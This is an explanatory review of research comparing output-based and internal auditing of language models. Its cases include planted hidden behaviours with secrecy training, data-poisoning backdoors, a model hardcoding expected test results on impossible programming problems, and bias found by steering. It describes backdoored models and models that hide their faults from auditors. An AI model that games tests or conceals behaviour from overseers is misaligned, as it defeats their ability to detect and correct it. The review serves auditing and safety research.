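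No internal tool helped with the model that praised Anthropic's researchers, but having the model write the user's messages did. It produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator then made the same claim and discovered the favouritism in 15 of 16 runs with one version and 14 with another.

Some failures happened after a tool had found good evidence. One planted behaviour was to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into the code. The autoencoder found features related to the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A steering vector meant to make models more honest reduced the success rate to 22.3 per cent, because models often admitted to faults they didn't have and the investigator followed these false leads.

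The tools were not tested on equal terms. The best output tools let the investigator supply a hint and returned replies to new prompts based on it. Three of the five internal tools accepted no instructions and always returned readings from the same 50 prompts. Text completion also had an advantage on models trained on documents, because it prompts them to produce the kind of text they were trained on. The benchmark is therefore good evidence about the 13 set-ups it tested, but weaker evidence about what each kind of access could achieve.

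### Comparing a poisoned model with the original

Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026), in *Localize-and-Detect*, looked for poisoned training data. In their setup, an attacker adds 10 to 50 poisoned examples to a set of 1,000 harmless ones, so that the model inserts text of the attacker's choice whenever it does one kind of task. One of their models put the word "Guatemala" into 87 per cent of its short poems. The auditor knew neither the task nor the text, but had a list of 141 possible tasks and could query the model as it was before the training.

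The auditor gives both models the same text and compares the probabilities they assign to the next token. If these are p and q for some token, and m is their average, the difference between the models is

½ Σ p log<sub>2</sub>(p/m) + ½ Σ q log<sub>2</sub>(q/m),

summed over all tokens. It is 0 if the models agree completely and 1 if they never consider the same token. If only two tokens are possible, and one model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 while the other gives 0.1 and 0.9, the difference is 0.53. The auditor averages this over many positions and prompts for each task and makes a shortlist of the three tasks with the largest differences.

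The shortlist based on model outputs included the poisoned task for 73 of 108 poisoned models. Three tasks chosen at random would have included it for about two models. The researchers also made shortlists from two internal signals: the change in the model's final activations (its hidden states) and the change in the output of its last attention layer, which combines information from different positions in the text. These shortlists included the poisoned task for 25 and 29 models, respectively. The internal methods used fewer prompts, but the output method still found the task for 66 models when it used the same prompts.

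A model computes its output probabilities from its final activations, so those activations must contain at least as much information about the poisoning as the probabilities do. The difference in results probably comes from how the two methods used that information. The internal methods averaged the activations for a task before comparing the models, so a change in one direction at one position could cancel an opposite change elsewhere. They also gave every direction equal weight when measuring distance, including directions with little effect on the next word. The output method compared the models at each position before averaging, and the last layer had already given more weight to the directions that affect the next word.

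The poisoned task made the shortlist for all 108 when the same two internal signals were compared with those of clean models, which had similar training without the poison. This comparison requires a clean model trained on the task in question, which an auditor will seldom have. Even then, a high ranking may show only that a model has trained on a task. In three pairs of poisoned and clean models trained on the same task, the attention signal ranked that task first for both models in each pair.

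The output method also needs a second step after the shortlist to detect poisoning, in which it searches the replies for recurring words that the original model never used. The full method identified the correct task for 56 of the 108 poisoned models and wrongly flagged 1 of 30 clean ones. Many of the misses were models on which the attack had hardly worked. The method identified the task for 45 of the 53 models that produced the planted text in at least 60 per cent of their replies. It does need the correct task on its list. When Sun and colleagues removed that task, the method classified 100 of the 108 poisoned models as clean.

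### A good judgement behind a bad answer

In these comparisons, output methods usually did better than internal ones. But Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, describe a model whose activations were useful even though its answers were useless. They planted nothing in the model but could still score the results, because the right answers followed from logic.

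Researchers gave a small 0.6-billion-parameter model a list of premises and a possible conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed. The model answered YES to all 1,703 questions. On a set of 1,200 questions, half with valid conclusions, it was therefore right half the time. Yet simple probes trained on its activations separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964, where guessing would give 0.5. The researchers trained each probe on 29 types of logical argument and tested it on a 30th type, so it could not succeed by memorising the arguments.

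Much of this information had reached the model's output scores. The margin is the score for YES minus the score for NO, so the model answers YES whenever the margin is positive. The margins were always positive, so the model always answered YES, but they tended to be higher for valid conclusions (AUROC 0.887). Raising the cut-off from 0 to about 2.93 increased accuracy from 50 to 81 per cent. An outsider who could see the scores, and knew only that half the conclusions were valid, could have done as well by using the median margin as the cut-off. Putting four worked examples in the prompt had nearly the same effect, mainly because they lowered the margins until about half were negative.

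Villuri and colleagues distinguish three reasons why a model's answers might be uninformative.

| Case | The margin | The probe | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge expressed badly | Informative | Informative | A better cut-off |
| Knowledge not expressed | Uninformative | Informative | Internal access |
| Knowledge absent | Uninformative | Uninformative | Neither |

The small model was mostly an example of knowledge expressed badly. The probe's advantage over the margin, 0.076, measures what the scores did not express. In an 8-billion-parameter model, the advantage was only 0.008. The layer that produces the scores may make little use of the direction that the probe found, so such a gap need not indicate deliberate concealment.

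In a second task, an ant moves around a grid and the model has to check where it ends up. On routes of four to six moves, the margin had an AUROC of 0.54 and the probe 0.58, both close to guessing. This suggests that the model didn't know the answer, although a more complicated classifier might have found it where a simple probe couldn't. On routes of two or three moves, the margin had an AUROC of 0.59 and the probe 0.70, so the activations contained information that the scores mostly didn't reflect.

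Some of the success on the logic task came from the wording of the conclusions, because false statements often sound less plausible. Probes still reached an AUROC of 0.817 when the model had not seen the premises. The best evidence that the model used the premises comes from invalid conclusions made by swapping roles, such as changing "the dog chased the cat" to "the cat chased the dog". For these, the AUROC was 0.915 with the premises and 0.592 without them.

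The study also gives a reason to be careful with similar claims about longer answers. When models had to write a conclusion themselves, ten simple features that an observer could get by reading the answers, such as their length and whether they were complete, predicted errors about as well as the probes did, or better.

### Bias that one output test missed

In *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026) looked for bias that had arisen in ordinary training. They asked publicly available models to make decisions in four simulated settings, including lending and criminal trials. For their output test of gender bias in lending, they changed only the gender stated in an applicant's profile. For the internal test, they left the gender out and changed the model's activations. They found a direction that separated masculine from feminine language, removed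 the part of the activations that lay along it for each applicant, and then added the direction back in varying amounts. The bias score was the average change in the decision for each unit added.

When Llama-3.1-8B judged credit risk, the output test found a gap of 0.7 percentage points between men and women. Steering found a gap of 5.1 points, with male applicants more likely to get a "bad" rating. In the criminal trials, the only evidence was a remark by the defendant in either African American or mainstream white English. Changing the dialect altered the conviction rate of Saul-7B, a model built for legal work, by less than 3 points, while steering along a race direction altered it by about 20. For most models in the other two settings, university admissions and medical diagnosis, both tests found differences of under 1 point, so steering does not always find large biases.

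Nobody planted these biases, so there is no correct figure to check the results against. Steering shows what would happen if the activations moved along a certain direction, but real applications might never move them that far. The size of the effect also depends on how the researchers choose and scale the direction. With a race direction taken from a different set of texts, the effect for Saul-7B fell from 20 points to 4.6. The output tests were even less consistent. Stating the defendant's race outright, instead of changing the dialect, produced a difference of nearly 15 points with the opposite sign.

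Cyberey and colleagues then tried a better output test for lending. They replaced applicants' stated gender with first names that US records link to only one sex. For Llama-3.1-8B, the gap grew from 0.7 to 4.3 points, close to the 5.1 points from steering. This is good evidence that steering had found a real bias. It also means an outsider could have found most of that bias by using names, though the internal result gave the researchers a reason to keep looking.

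### How the results fit together

An auditor with internal access can also run every output test, so she has at least as much information as an outsider. But what she learns depends on the usable information, the part her tools can extract. In these studies, the internal tools often extracted less than a well-chosen set of prompts did.

The inside-access methods worked best when researchers could give them examples of what to look for. The probes had conclusions labeled valid or invalid, and the steering test had masculine and feminine texts. In the poisoning study, the internal signals became much better once researchers had clean models to compare with. An auditor who doesn't know what is wrong with a model cannot supply such examples.

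Output methods are better suited to that kind of open search, because the model produces a lot of text that the auditor can read directly for anything odd. They are less reliable when the odd behaviour occurs only on rare inputs. Auditors can also combine the two kinds of evidence. For example, the autoencoder's features about AI governance suggested a hypothesis, which the investigator tested by asking the model about AI policy.

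### What planted facts can show

An auditor who finds nothing wrong with an ordinary model cannot tell whether there was anything to find. When researchers plant a fault, they can tell whether an auditor has missed it. The hardest models in *AuditBench* had learned from conversations and had the stronger secrecy training. Averaged over all the tools, investigators found the planted behaviour in these models in only 22.2 per cent of runs, even with ten guesses each. This is strong evidence that these investigators and tools can overlook a behaviour that is present.

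Success with a planted fault is weaker evidence, because a short burst of training on one subject may leave unusually clear traces. Sheshadri and colleagues cite work by Julian Minder and others which found that such training changes a small and readable part of a model's activations. Traits that develop through months of varied training may be more spread out and harder to read. Planting a fault can also make it easier to detect from the model's outputs. A model trained on documents about its own fault may reproduce them when asked to continue a text, and secrecy training that covers only the assistant's replies leaves the model able to reveal the fault in other kinds of text. The results therefore can't simply be discounted by the same amount for every method.

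An investigator scored against a planted fault may also get no credit for reporting a real problem that the model already had. Even an investigator who correctly names the planted behaviour has not explained how the network produces it, since several explanations may fit the same activations.

A developer could plant faults in copies of a new model and count how many its auditors find. If they found nine out of ten, the developer would have good reason to rely on them to find the same kinds of fault in that model. The result would not show how often such faults arise in ordinary training, or whether the auditors would recognise a fault that nobody had thought to plant.
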